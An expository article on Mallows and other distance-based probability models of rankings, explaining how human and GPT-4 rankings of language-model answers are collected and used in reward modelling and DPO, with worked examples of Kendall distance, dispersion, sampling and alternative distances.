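# Mallows and other distance-based models of human preference rankings over AI outputs

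## How people rank AI answers, and what a model of rankings must explain

A distance-based ranking model assigns a probability to every possible ordering of a set of items. One ordering is the centre, and the further another ordering is from it, the less probable that ordering is. The best-known example is the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It has only recently been used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe *MallowsPO* as the first training method for these programs derived from the Mallows model.

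Developers use people's rankings of answers to finish training a language model. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet makes a poor assistant, so developers show people several answers to the same prompt (the user's request), ask which are better, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the better kind. People disagree about which answers are better, so learning from their judgments requires an assumption about how those judgments arise. The usual assumption is that every answer has a hidden score, whereas distance-based models assume a hidden ordering of the answers.

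### From a prompt to a recorded ranking

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors judged answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A rater first reads the prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and tries to infer what its author wanted, skipping it if the task is very unclear. The rater then takes the answers one at a time, giving each an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and marking yes or no for a series of problems, such as failing to follow the instruction, containing violent content or giving harmful advice. On a second page, the rater sees all the answers together and sorts them into slots from best to worst. Answers of similar quality may share a slot, and OpenAI encouraged such ties.

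Suppose a rater ranks four answers, A, B, C and D, as B≻A≻C≻D, where ≻ means "is better than". This ranking, written $\mu$, is a permutation of the four answers. The position of answer $y$ is $\mu(y)$, and a smaller number means a better answer. Here $\mu(B)=1$, $\mu(A)=2$, $\mu(C)=3$ and $\mu(D)=4$.

A ranking depends on the rater's instructions as well as on the rater. When OpenAI collected training data, it told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore rank the same four answers differently under the two sets of instructions without being inconsistent.

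Many projects ask for less than a full ranking. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, put the common formats into one notation: the rater sees a set $S$ of answers and names the best $k$ of them in order. A pairwise comparison is the case of two answers and $k=1$. Each format leaves a different number of complete rankings open, as the case of four answers shows:

| What the rater reports | Example | Complete rankings of A, B, C, D that fit |
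|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | B≻A≻C≻D | 1 |
| Top-2 list | B first, A second | 2 |
| Best of the set | B is the best of the four | 6 |
| One pair | B≻A | 12 |

The last column also shows how to handle incomplete data. Once a model assigns a probability to every complete ranking, the probability of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of the complete rankings that fit it. So one model can, in principle, cover all four formats.

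Rankings can also come from scores. If a judge gives A 4.5 points and B 3.75, the ranking is A≻B, which omits the size of the gap. The judge can also be a language model. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompts one to write a short explanation of each answer's merits and then rank all the answers from best to worst, with an equals sign for ties.

### Three datasets

For InstructGPT, OpenAI gathered rankings on about 33,000 training prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Rankings saved the raters time, because ranking $K$ answers once yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or six for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI dropped the ties and split each ranking into all of its pairs, so that B≻A≻C≻D became B≻A, B≻C, B≻D, A≻C, A≻D and C≻D. At first the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the model trained on them overfitted within a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues attributed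 this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one training step fixed the problem. This suggests that a ranking of four answers carries less information than six independent comparisons would.

Many academic studies discard even more of the ranking. According to Tang and Feng, researchers in these studies use an automatic scorer to grade several answers and keep only the highest and the lowest, which reduces a ranking of four answers to a single pair.

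OpenAssistant, a volunteer project with over 13,500 contributors, deliberately collected several rankings of the same answers because human preferences vary too much to rely on one ranker's opinion, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). Volunteers dragged two or more replies to the same message into order. In its guidelines, the project told them to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to disregard their personal beliefs and the length of the reply. The project's settings, which changed over time, list three required rankings.

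OpenAssistant then merged the rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, Nicolaus Tideman's voting rule. For every pair of replies, the rule counts how many volunteers prefer each one. It accepts these majority verdicts from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. In the project's own example, two volunteers vote A≻B≻C and one votes B≻A≻C. A and B each beat C by three to zero, and A beats B by two to one, so the merged ranking is A≻B≻C. Three unanimous votes for A≻B≻C would produce the same result, so a researcher who works from the merged ranking loses the disagreement among volunteers. Another limitation for studying AI answers is that people wrote most of the replies. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning on their rankings brought smaller gains than OpenAI had reported.

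*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four language models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four answers in the same query so that it would apply one standard to them. The average of the four marks determines each answer's rank, so an answer with marks of 5, 5, 3 and 3 ties with one that has 3, 3, 5 and 5, although the two have opposite strengths. The dataset contains 340,025 pairs, fewer than the 383,802 that 63,967 sets of four would give without ties, probably because some answers tied. People were involved only in checking GPT-4's judgments. Three students judged 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the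 time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

InstructGPT and OpenAssistant rely on human judgement, and UltraFeedback on a machine's. Only OpenAssistant set out to have several people rank the same replies. OpenAI must have shown some comparisons to more than one rater, since it reports how often its raters agreed, but its training procedure ignores who gave which verdict. The number of raters per prompt matters because a single ranking cannot show why a rater put D first. The rater may have made a mistake, or may have a settled taste for short answers that a third of all raters share. Several rankings of the same four answers begin to separate these explanations.

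### Too many orderings for a table

The most direct way to describe a population of raters would be a table of every possible ranking and its probability. With $n$ answers, there are $n$ candidates for first place, $n-1$ for second, and so on, which gives $n! = n\times(n-1)\times\dots\times 1$ rankings. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, nine (the most that OpenAI's raters saw at once) have 362,880, and ten have 3,628,800.

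No one has enough data to estimate a separate probability for every ordering. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and OpenAI's whole collection has fewer than a tenth as many prompts. The prompts can't be pooled in any simple way either, because each has its own answers, so the number of rankings per prompt is what matters. OpenAssistant has three per prompt, and even with only four replies there would be 23 free probabilities to estimate from them. Most orderings would get a probability of zero only because nobody happened to submit them.

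A usable model must assign probabilities to all $n!$ rankings of $n$ answers using only a few parameters. It must also give probabilities for pairs, best choices and top-$k$ lists, because much of the data comes in those forms. It must fit both prompts on which raters agree and prompts on which they disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) observed that the comparisons raters make have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the candidates are similar.

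### Models built on scores

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, deals with pairs. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a real number $r(x,y)$, its score or reward, and sets

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{q_1}{q_1+q_2}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad q_i=e^{r(x,y_i)},\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that raters prefer the first. Equal scores give 0.5, and a much higher score for the first answer gives a probability close to 1. Suppose $e^{r}$ equals 8 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Then raters prefer A to B with probability 8/12, or about 0.67, and A to D with probability 8/9, or about 0.89. These probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

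The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) credits Plackett and Luce with introducing it independently of each other. It treats a ranking as a sequence of choices. The rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on down, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

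With the numbers above, A≻B≻C≻D has probability 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.203. The reverse order, D≻C≻B≻A, has probability 1/15 × 1/7 × 1/3, or about 0.003. With two answers, the formula is Bradley–Terry. The four scores determine the probabilities of all 24 rankings, and only the three gaps between neighbouring scores matter.

Splitting a ranking into pairs and applying Bradley–Terry to each pair gives a different probability from Plackett–Luce, even with the same scores. For A≻B≻C≻D, multiplying the six pair probabilities as though they were independent gives about 0.169, against 0.203 under Plackett–Luce. The product is lower because treating the pairs as independent assigns some probability to impossible outcomes. Six pairwise results can combine in 64 ways, and 40 of those include a cycle such as A≻B, B≻C, C≻A, which no ranking can contain.

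### From scores to a trained language model

Developers use these formulas in two main ways. The older is to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer of a pair, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\psi$ for the network's adjustable weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

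where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is maximum likelihood: the network learns scores under which Bradley–Terry gives the raters' actual verdicts as high a probability as possible.

The language model itself enters as a policy $\pi$, a distribution over answers in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In a second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers earn high rewards without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood beforehand:

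$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

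The newer way skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), start from the fact that this maximisation has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $C(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $C(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

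$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log C(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $C(x)$ cancels. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta$ for the part of the reward that survives:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

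The DPO loss is then the reward-model loss with $h_\theta$ in the place of $r_\psi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The policy itself supplies $h_\theta$, so no separate network has to learn it. If $\beta=0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied difference in reward is $0.1\times\log 4$, about 0.14, and the implied probability that a rater prefers A to B is about 0.53. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implied rewards order the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

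This derivation uses Bradley–Terry only in the step from rewards to the probability of a verdict, so a different ranking model can replace it there. Rafailov and colleagues themselves use Plackett–Luce instead when raters order more than two answers. Tang and Feng extend the substitution to any ranking model that depends on the answers only through their rewards and has a tractable likelihood.

### One ordering with scatter around it

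Distance-based models serve the same purpose but assume that raters share an underlying order, such as A≻B≻C≻D, and that each reports a disturbed copy of it. This shared order is called the central ranking, $\mu_0$. Slight disturbances are common, so B≻A≻C≻D appears often, while complete reversals are rare. The model needs a measure of the distance between two rankings and a rule for how fast probability falls with distance. In the Mallows model, each additional unit of distance multiplies the probability by a constant factor, the dispersion $\phi$. For four answers, the parameters are one ordering and one number, instead of three score gaps.

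The dispersion attracted Chen and colleagues because people agree more on some prompts than on others. People will agree that 2 is the right answer to "1 + 1", but not that New York is the best American city to live in. Their argument that Bradley–Terry takes no account of such differences is a little too strong, since a reward model can score two answers far apart for one prompt and close together for another, and close scores do imply divided verdicts. But Bradley–Terry has no separate parameter for agreement, so the gap between A and B has to determine both which answer is better and how reliably raters will say so. In a model with a central ranking, the order determines which answer is better, and the dispersion governs how reliably raters follow that order for all the answers to a prompt. Using one dispersion value is a limitation when a prompt has one obvious winner and two nearly identical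 losers, because raters will be almost unanimous about the top of the list and close to guessing at the bottom.

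## The Mallows model, step by step

The Mallows model measures how far apart two rankings are by counting the pairs of answers that they order differently. Statisticians call this count the Kendall distance, after Maurice Kendall. For a ranking $\mu$ and the central ranking $\mu_0$ it is

$$d(\mu,\mu_0)=\#\Big\{\{y,y'\}:\ \big(\mu(y)-\mu(y')\big)\big(\mu_0(y)-\mu_0(y')\big)<0\Big\}.$$

The product is negative exactly when one ranking puts $y$ ahead of $y'$ and the other puts it behind.

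Suppose the central ranking is A≻B≻C≻D and a rater reports C≻A≻D≻B. The rater agrees with the central ranking on A and B, on A and D, and on C and D, but puts C ahead of A, C ahead of B, and D ahead of B, so the distance is 3. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Starting from the rater's ranking, the swaps are C with A, then D with B, then C with B.

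For $n$ answers, the distance ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to $n(n-1)/2$, when one is the reverse of the other. With four answers, the maximum is 6. Every pair of answers counts equally, so a rater who swaps the two best answers is as far from the centre as one who swaps the two worst. Other distances weigh such disagreements differently.

### From distances to probabilities

The Mallows model gives each ranking the probability

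$$P(\mu)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\mu_0)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\mu'}\phi^{\,d(\mu',\mu_0)},\qquad 0<\phi\le 1.$$

The numerator is the ranking's weight, and each reversed pair multiplies it by $\phi$. The normalising constant $Z$ is the sum of the weights of all $n!$ rankings, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. $Z$ depends on $\phi$ and $n$ but not on the central ranking, because renaming the answers does not change the distance between any two rankings.

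With $\phi=0.5$, each additional reversed pair halves the probability. For four answers $Z$ is 4.922, and the 24 rankings fall into seven groups:

| Distance from A≻B≻C≻D | Number of rankings | Example | Probability of each | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A≻B≻C≻D | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 3 | B≻A≻C≻D | 0.102 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 5 | B≻C≻A≻D | 0.051 | 0.254 |
| 3 | 6 | C≻A≻D≻B | 0.025 | 0.152 |
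| 4 | 5 | C≻D≻A≻B | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 3 | D≻C≻A≻B | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 1 | D≻C≻B≻A | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The central ranking is the most probable single ranking, but four in five raters report a different one. The three rankings one swap away have a combined probability of 0.305, which is higher than the central ranking's. At this dispersion, a single reversed pair is therefore very weak evidence that a rater's tastes differ from everyone else's.

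Lower values of $\phi$ mean closer agreement. The central ranking has probability 0.74 at $\phi=0.1$ and 0.06 at $\phi=0.9$, which is close to the 0.04 that every ranking has at $\phi=1$.

Some authors write the weight as $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $\lambda=-\log\phi$, so $\phi=0.5$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.69$. Readers have to check which version a recent paper uses. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) use the model for people who choose with some error among options such as a chatbot's several valid replies. They write the weight as $e^{-\phi d}$ and call $\phi$ an accuracy parameter, so a large $\phi$ there means that people rarely err, whereas here it means that rankings scatter widely.

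For language models, Chen and colleagues give each prompt $x$ its own central ranking $\mu_0(\cdot\mid x)$ and dispersion $\phi(x)$, so the formula above describes rankings of the answers to one prompt.

### Mallows's judge

Colin Mallows published "Non-null ranking models. I" in *Biometrika* in 1957. In the null model, all rankings are equally likely. Mallows built alternatives to it from paired comparisons.

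*Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data* (Lu and Boutilier, 2014) describes Mallows's construction as a procedure. A judge compares every pair of items. Each comparison independently agrees with the central ranking with probability $1-p$ and contradicts it with probability $p$, where $p$ is at most one half. If the results form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again.

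The Mallows formula follows in two lines. Write $N=n(n-1)/2$ for the number of pairs. A ranking at distance $d$ from the centre needs $d$ wrong verdicts and $N-d$ right ones, so its probability is proportional to

$$p^{\,d}(1-p)^{N-d}=(1-p)^N\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}.$$

The factor $(1-p)^N$ is the same for every ranking, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, leaving $\phi^d$ with $\phi=p/(1-p)$. The dispersion $\phi$ is the odds of the judge getting a single comparison wrong. In the running example, $\phi=0.5$ means $p=1/3$, so the judge is right about each pair two times in three.

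The probability that all the verdicts form a consistent ranking is $(1-p)^N Z$. For four answers this is 0.43, so the judge has to start again more often than not. If the judge tossed a fair coin for every pair, the probability would be 0.375. For ten answers and the same $p$, fewer than four attempts in a million succeed.

Mallows simplified an older, more general model. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) lists it under the name of Bernard Babington Smith, who allegedly proposed it in 1950. It also keeps only consistent verdicts, but it gives every pair its own probability, which requires six parameters for four answers and 45 for ten. Mallows considered several ways to reduce that number. One was to take the pair probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. Another was to let a pair's probability depend on how many places apart the two items are in the central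 ranking. In the simplest version, which now carries his name, the probability depends only on which item ranks higher there.

The idea of a true order that people perceive with error is even older. The Marquis de Condorcet used it in 1785 to describe citizens voting on policies. He assumed that policies had an objective order from most to least beneficial, and that each voter judged any pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. He wanted to find the order most likely to be the true one and did not study the distribution itself.

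In this construction, disagreement comes from mistakes, which is implausible where tastes differ, as in Lu and Boutilier's example of a group choosing a restaurant. The formula can still describe such rankings if people's tastes happen to scatter around a common order in the right pattern, but then $p$ is not an error rate and the central ranking is not a fact that raters are trying to discover.

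### Building a ranking one answer at a time

With $n$ answers, $Z$ is a sum of $n!$ weights. We can compute this sum without listing all the rankings by inserting the answers one at a time, in their central order.

The list starts with A alone. B can go below A, which reverses no pair and has weight $1$, or above A, which reverses one pair and has weight $\phi$. C can then go at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, which reverses zero, one or two pairs, so its three places have weights $1$, $\phi$ and $\phi^2$. These weights are the same whether the list so far is A≻B or B≻A, because C is below both in the central ranking and each answer it goes above adds one reversed pair. D has four possible places, with weights $1$, $\phi$, $\phi^2$ and $\phi^3$.

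Every ranking of the four answers arises from exactly one series of insertions, and its weight $\phi^d$ is the product of the weights along the way. Adding up the weights of all the rankings therefore gives the product of the sums at each step:

$$Z=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{i-1}\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-\phi^{i}}{1-\phi},$$

where the second form holds for $\phi<1$. For four answers and $\phi=0.5$, this is $1\times1.5\times1.75\times1.875=4.922$. Nine answers need nine factors instead of 362,880 terms.

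The same steps produce random rankings. At each step, choose a place for the new answer with probability proportional to its weight. If $v$ is the number of answers that the $i$-th answer goes above, then

$$P(v)=\frac{\phi^{v}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{i-1}},\qquad v=0,1,\dots,i-1.$$

In the running example, B stays below A with probability 2/3. C goes above none, one or two answers with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and D goes above none, one, two or three with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The ranking C≻A≻D≻B results when B stays below A (2/3), C goes to the top (1/7), and D goes above B only (4/15). The product of these probabilities is 0.025, as in the table.

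The procedure samples exactly from the Mallows distribution and never has to restart. Lu and Boutilier carry out each insertion with a series of biased coin flips. The new answer starts at the bottom, and each flip decides whether it stays where it is or moves up one place. The expected number of flips grows in proportion to $n$ unless $\phi$ is close to 1, and in proportion to $n^2$ when $\phi$ equals 1. A researcher testing a fitting method can simulate a million raters almost at once, even for lists on which Mallows's judge would practically never finish.

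*The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter, 2004) gave this procedure its name. The paper studies how people choose subsets, as in approval voting, where each voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable. It uses a model of rankings to prove that one existing theory of such choices covers everything that another can explain. The repeated insertion model allows any insertion probabilities that don't depend on the order of the earlier items, and the Mallows model is the special case with the probabilities above.

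Insertion also gives the mean distance from the centre. On average B goes above 1/3 of an answer, C above 4/7 and D above 11/15. These add up to 1.64, so a typical rater reverses between one and two of the six pairs. For $\phi<1$ the general formula, which Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, take from Persi Diaconis and Arun Ram, is

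$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(\mu,\mu_0)\big]=\frac{n\phi}{1-\phi}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i\,\phi^{i}}{1-\phi^{i}}.$$

### The chance of coming first

The probability that an answer comes first also follows from the normalising constant. Any ranking that starts with C reverses C's pairs with A and B but not its pair with D, which contributes a factor of $0.5^2=0.25$ to the ranking's weight. The other three answers can follow in any order, and the weights of those orders add up to the normalising constant for three answers, $1.5\times1.75=2.625$. The rankings that start with C therefore have a total weight of $0.25\times2.625=0.656$, and dividing by 4.922 gives a probability of 0.133.

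The same reasoning works for the answer in any central position $i$. It has $i-1$ better answers to beat, so

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ comes first})=\frac{\phi^{\,i-1}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{n-1}}.$$

The probabilities that A, B, C and D come first are 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067. Each answer after A comes first half as often as the one above it in the central ranking, because $\phi=0.5$. A lands in first, second, third and fourth place with these same four probabilities, because A in position $i$ has $i-1$ answers wrongly ahead of it.

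### The chance that two answers keep their order

For neighbours in the central ranking, such as A and B, we can find the probability that one beats the other by swapping the two. Swapping them in any ranking with A ahead of B, and leaving everything else in place, adds 1 to the distance for the pair itself. The rest of the distance stays the same because C and D are worse than both, so any disagreement that the swap removes for one of the two answers reappears for the other. Every ranking with B ahead of A therefore has a partner with A ahead of B that is $1/\phi$ times as probable, and A beats B with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, or 0.667.

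Answers that are further apart keep their order more often. A and D are three places apart. Just before D joins the list, A is first, second or third among A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If A is first, D ends up below it unless D goes above all three answers, so A stays ahead with probability 14/15. If A is second, D may go above one answer at most (12/15), and if A is third, D has to stay at the bottom (8/15). Altogether,

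$$P(A\succ D)=\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac{14}{15}+\tfrac27\cdot\tfrac{12}{15}+\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac{8}{15}=\tfrac{88}{105}\approx0.838.$$

The general case runs the same way. Let the two answers be $s$ places apart in the central ranking. Answers below both of them join the list later and can't change which of the two is ahead. Answers above both don't matter either, as one can see by building the ranking from the worst answer upwards. So it is enough to consider the $s+1$ answers from the better one to the worse one. Before the worse one joins, $u$ answers stand ahead of the better one, and the worse one then goes above $v$ answers. The two keep their central order when $u+v\le s-1$, and adding up the probabilities of those cases gives

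$$P(\text{central order kept})=\frac{\sum_{u=0}^{s-1}\sum_{v=0}^{s-1-u}\phi^{u+v}}{(1+\dots+\phi^{s-1})(1+\dots+\phi^{s})}=h(s+1)-h(s),\qquad h(k)=\frac{k}{1-\phi^{k}}.$$

The formula with $h$ holds for $\phi<1$, and at $\phi=1$ the probability is one half. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, credit the result to Mallows's original article. In the running example, $h(1)$ to $h(4)$ are 2, 2.667, 3.429 and 4.267, so the probabilities are 0.667 for answers one place apart, 0.762 for two and 0.838 for three. Three pairs each reverse with probability 0.333, two with 0.238 and one with 0.162. Summed over all six pairs, these probabilities come to 1.64, which confirms the mean distance.

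Marden warns against confusing these probabilities with the ones used to construct the model. Mallows's judge prefers A to D with probability 0.667 in a single comparison, but A finishes ahead of D in 83.8% of the reported rankings because the judge discards cycles. Once A is ahead of B and B is ahead of D, only A≻D is consistent, so the remaining rankings contain fewer mistakes about distant pairs. The distinction matters when a rater has seen only two answers. Under Mallows's construction, the probability of A≻D is 0.838 if the rater imagines a complete ranking and reports one pair from it, but 0.667 if the rater simply compares the two answers.

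Busa-Fekete and colleagues also derive from the formula that, since neighbours are the closest pairs, no pair can have a probability strictly between $\phi/(1+\phi)$ and $1/(1+\phi)$, or between 1/3 and 2/3 in the running example. Their algorithm for finding the best item collects one comparison at a time and relies on this gap to decide each pair quickly. The gap also makes a single dispersion value a poor fit for near-identical answers. If raters split about evenly between B and C, a Mallows model can match that only by raising $\phi$ towards 1, which makes A and D nearly indistinguishable as well.

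The formula does not include the total number of answers. If A and B are neighbours, they keep their order with probability 0.667 whether the list has two answers or two hundred. This is convenient for language models, which can produce practically unlimited answers to a prompt, and Chen and colleagues point out that Mallows models extend even to infinitely many items. However, the probability does depend on how many answers are ranked between A and B. Adding one whose quality lies between theirs puts them two places apart and, at the same $\phi$, raises the probability of A≻B from 0.667 to 0.762, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

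### Why φ means different things for short and long lists

It is tempting to read $\phi$ as a general measure of disagreement and to compare it across prompts. That works only if the prompts have equally many answers. Boehmer and colleagues show that when $\phi$ stays the same and the list grows, rankings become more and more similar to the central one, relative to how different they could be. The following figures are for $\phi=0.5$:

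| Answers | Pairs | Mean number of reversed pairs | Mean share reversed | Probability that the best answer comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.64 | 27% | 0.533 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 16% | 0.500 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 97.3 | 2% | 0.500 |

The insertion procedure explains the falling share. However long the list is, a new answer starts at the bottom and moves above fewer than $\phi/(1-\phi)$ others on average, which is fewer than one when $\phi=0.5$. The number of reversed pairs therefore grows roughly in proportion to $n$, while the total number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to $n^2$. In OpenAI's InstructGPT data, raters ordered between four and nine answers. If $\phi$ were 0.5 at every list length, they would reverse on average 27% of the pairs on the shortest lists and 17% on the longest.

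To make lists of different lengths comparable, Boehmer and colleagues recommend a normalised dispersion, which divides the mean distance by its value when all rankings are equally likely:

$$\text{norm-}\phi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[d(\mu,\mu_0)\big]}{n(n-1)/4}.$$

Norm-$\phi$ approaches 0 as the reported rankings concentrate on the central ranking, and equals 1 when rankings are completely random. At $\phi=0.5$, it is 0.55 for four answers and 0.32 for ten. With ten answers, it reaches 0.55 only when $\phi$ is about 0.69. No simple formula converts norm-$\phi$ back to $\phi$, but norm-$\phi$ always rises with $\phi$, so a computer can find $\phi$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

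The authors checked which version fits real rankings of different lengths, using media rankings of American college football teams, Spotify's daily song charts and the stages of the Tour de France. Finding the best central ranking exactly is too slow for such long lists, so they used a faster measure of how far the rankings in a collection are from being identical. In all three datasets, this measure stayed about the same as the number of items grew, as it does in the normalised model. With the ordinary parameter, Spotify charts of 50 to 60 songs gave a $\phi$ of about 0.6 and charts of 160 songs about 0.8. A reader who saw only those two values could conclude that listening habits are less stable for longer charts.

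Simulations can mislead in the same way. In an experiment by Busa-Fekete's group, a new algorithm beat its rival at low values of $\phi$ with ten items, and also at higher values when there were 20 items. The group took this as a sign that the algorithm's advantage grows with the number of items. Boehmer and colleagues object that at the same $\phi$, 20 items produce relatively more uniform rankings than ten, so the second test may have used data that suited the algorithm better.

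They also imagine a company that asks people to rank five conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, and estimates $\phi$ at 0.5 for the first set and 0.9 for the second. The company concludes that the provocative advertisements divide opinion more. They argue that this inference is unsafe, but the conclusion still holds here after the correction. The mean share of reversed pairs is about 25% for the five and 35% for the 25, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the estimates of $\phi$.

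With norm-$\phi$ fixed at 0.55, the probability that the best answer comes first falls from 0.53 among four answers to 0.32 among ten. With $\phi$ fixed at 0.5, that probability approaches $1-\phi$ as the list grows (last column of the table). Fixing $\phi$ amounts to assuming that additional answers join at the bottom of the central ranking, where they are rarely ranked above the best one. Fixing norm-$\phi$ is more like assuming that the additional answers vary randomly in quality, so that some are nearly as good as the best.

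Boehmer and colleagues think the ordinary $\phi$ may suit published lists of the top smartphones, because lengthening such a list adds worse phones. But a developer who wants nine answers to a prompt instead of four usually draws five more from the same language models, and any of them may be the best. The normalised parameter therefore looks like the better choice for comparing disagreement between prompts with different numbers of answers, although Boehmer and colleagues' only evidence for it comes from football, music and cycling.

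## Other distances and position-dependent dispersion

The Mallows formula works with any distance between rankings, and the choice of distance determines which disagreements count as slight in the model. Mallows's 1957 article included the Kendall distance and a sum of squared differences in position, now named after Charles Spearman. Diaconis later extended the model to several more distances.

Two of the alternatives add up how far each answer has moved from its central position. The Spearman distance squares the moves, and the footrule takes their absolute size:

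$$d_{\text{Spearman}}=\sum_y\big(\mu(y)-\mu_0(y)\big)^2,\qquad d_{\text{footrule}}=\sum_y\big|\mu(y)-\mu_0(y)\big|.$$

The Hamming distance is the number of answers that are not in their central position. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other, where the swapped answers need not be neighbours. The Ulam distance is the smallest number of answers that one has to take out and put back somewhere else. Measured from A≻B≻C≻D, three rankings compare as follows:

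| Distance | B≻A≻C≻D (top two swapped) | B≻C≻D≻A (best answer last) | D≻B≻C≻A (ends swapped) | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Spearman | 2 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Footrule | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Cayley | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hamming | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ulam | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In B≻C≻D≻A, answer A drops three places and the others each rise by one, so the Spearman distance is 9+1+1+1=12 and the footrule is 3+1+1+1=6. Every answer is out of place, which makes the Hamming distance 4. But the rater has moved only one answer, so the Ulam distance is 1. (In a similar example with three answers, Chen and colleagues print a Spearman distance of 4 between the positions (3,2,1) and (1,2,3). The sum is 4+0+4=8.)

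The same $\phi$ has a different effect under each distance, because the weights can shrink much further when the maximum distance is 20 than when it is 3. To compare the distances fairly, we can choose $\phi$ separately for each so that the central ranking always has probability 0.203, as in the running example. Under the Ulam distance, dropping A to the bottom and swapping it with B are then equally probable, at 0.061 each. The drop is a quarter as probable as the swap under the Kendall distance (0.025 against 0.102), and less than a tenth as probable under the Spearman distance (0.011 against 0.125).

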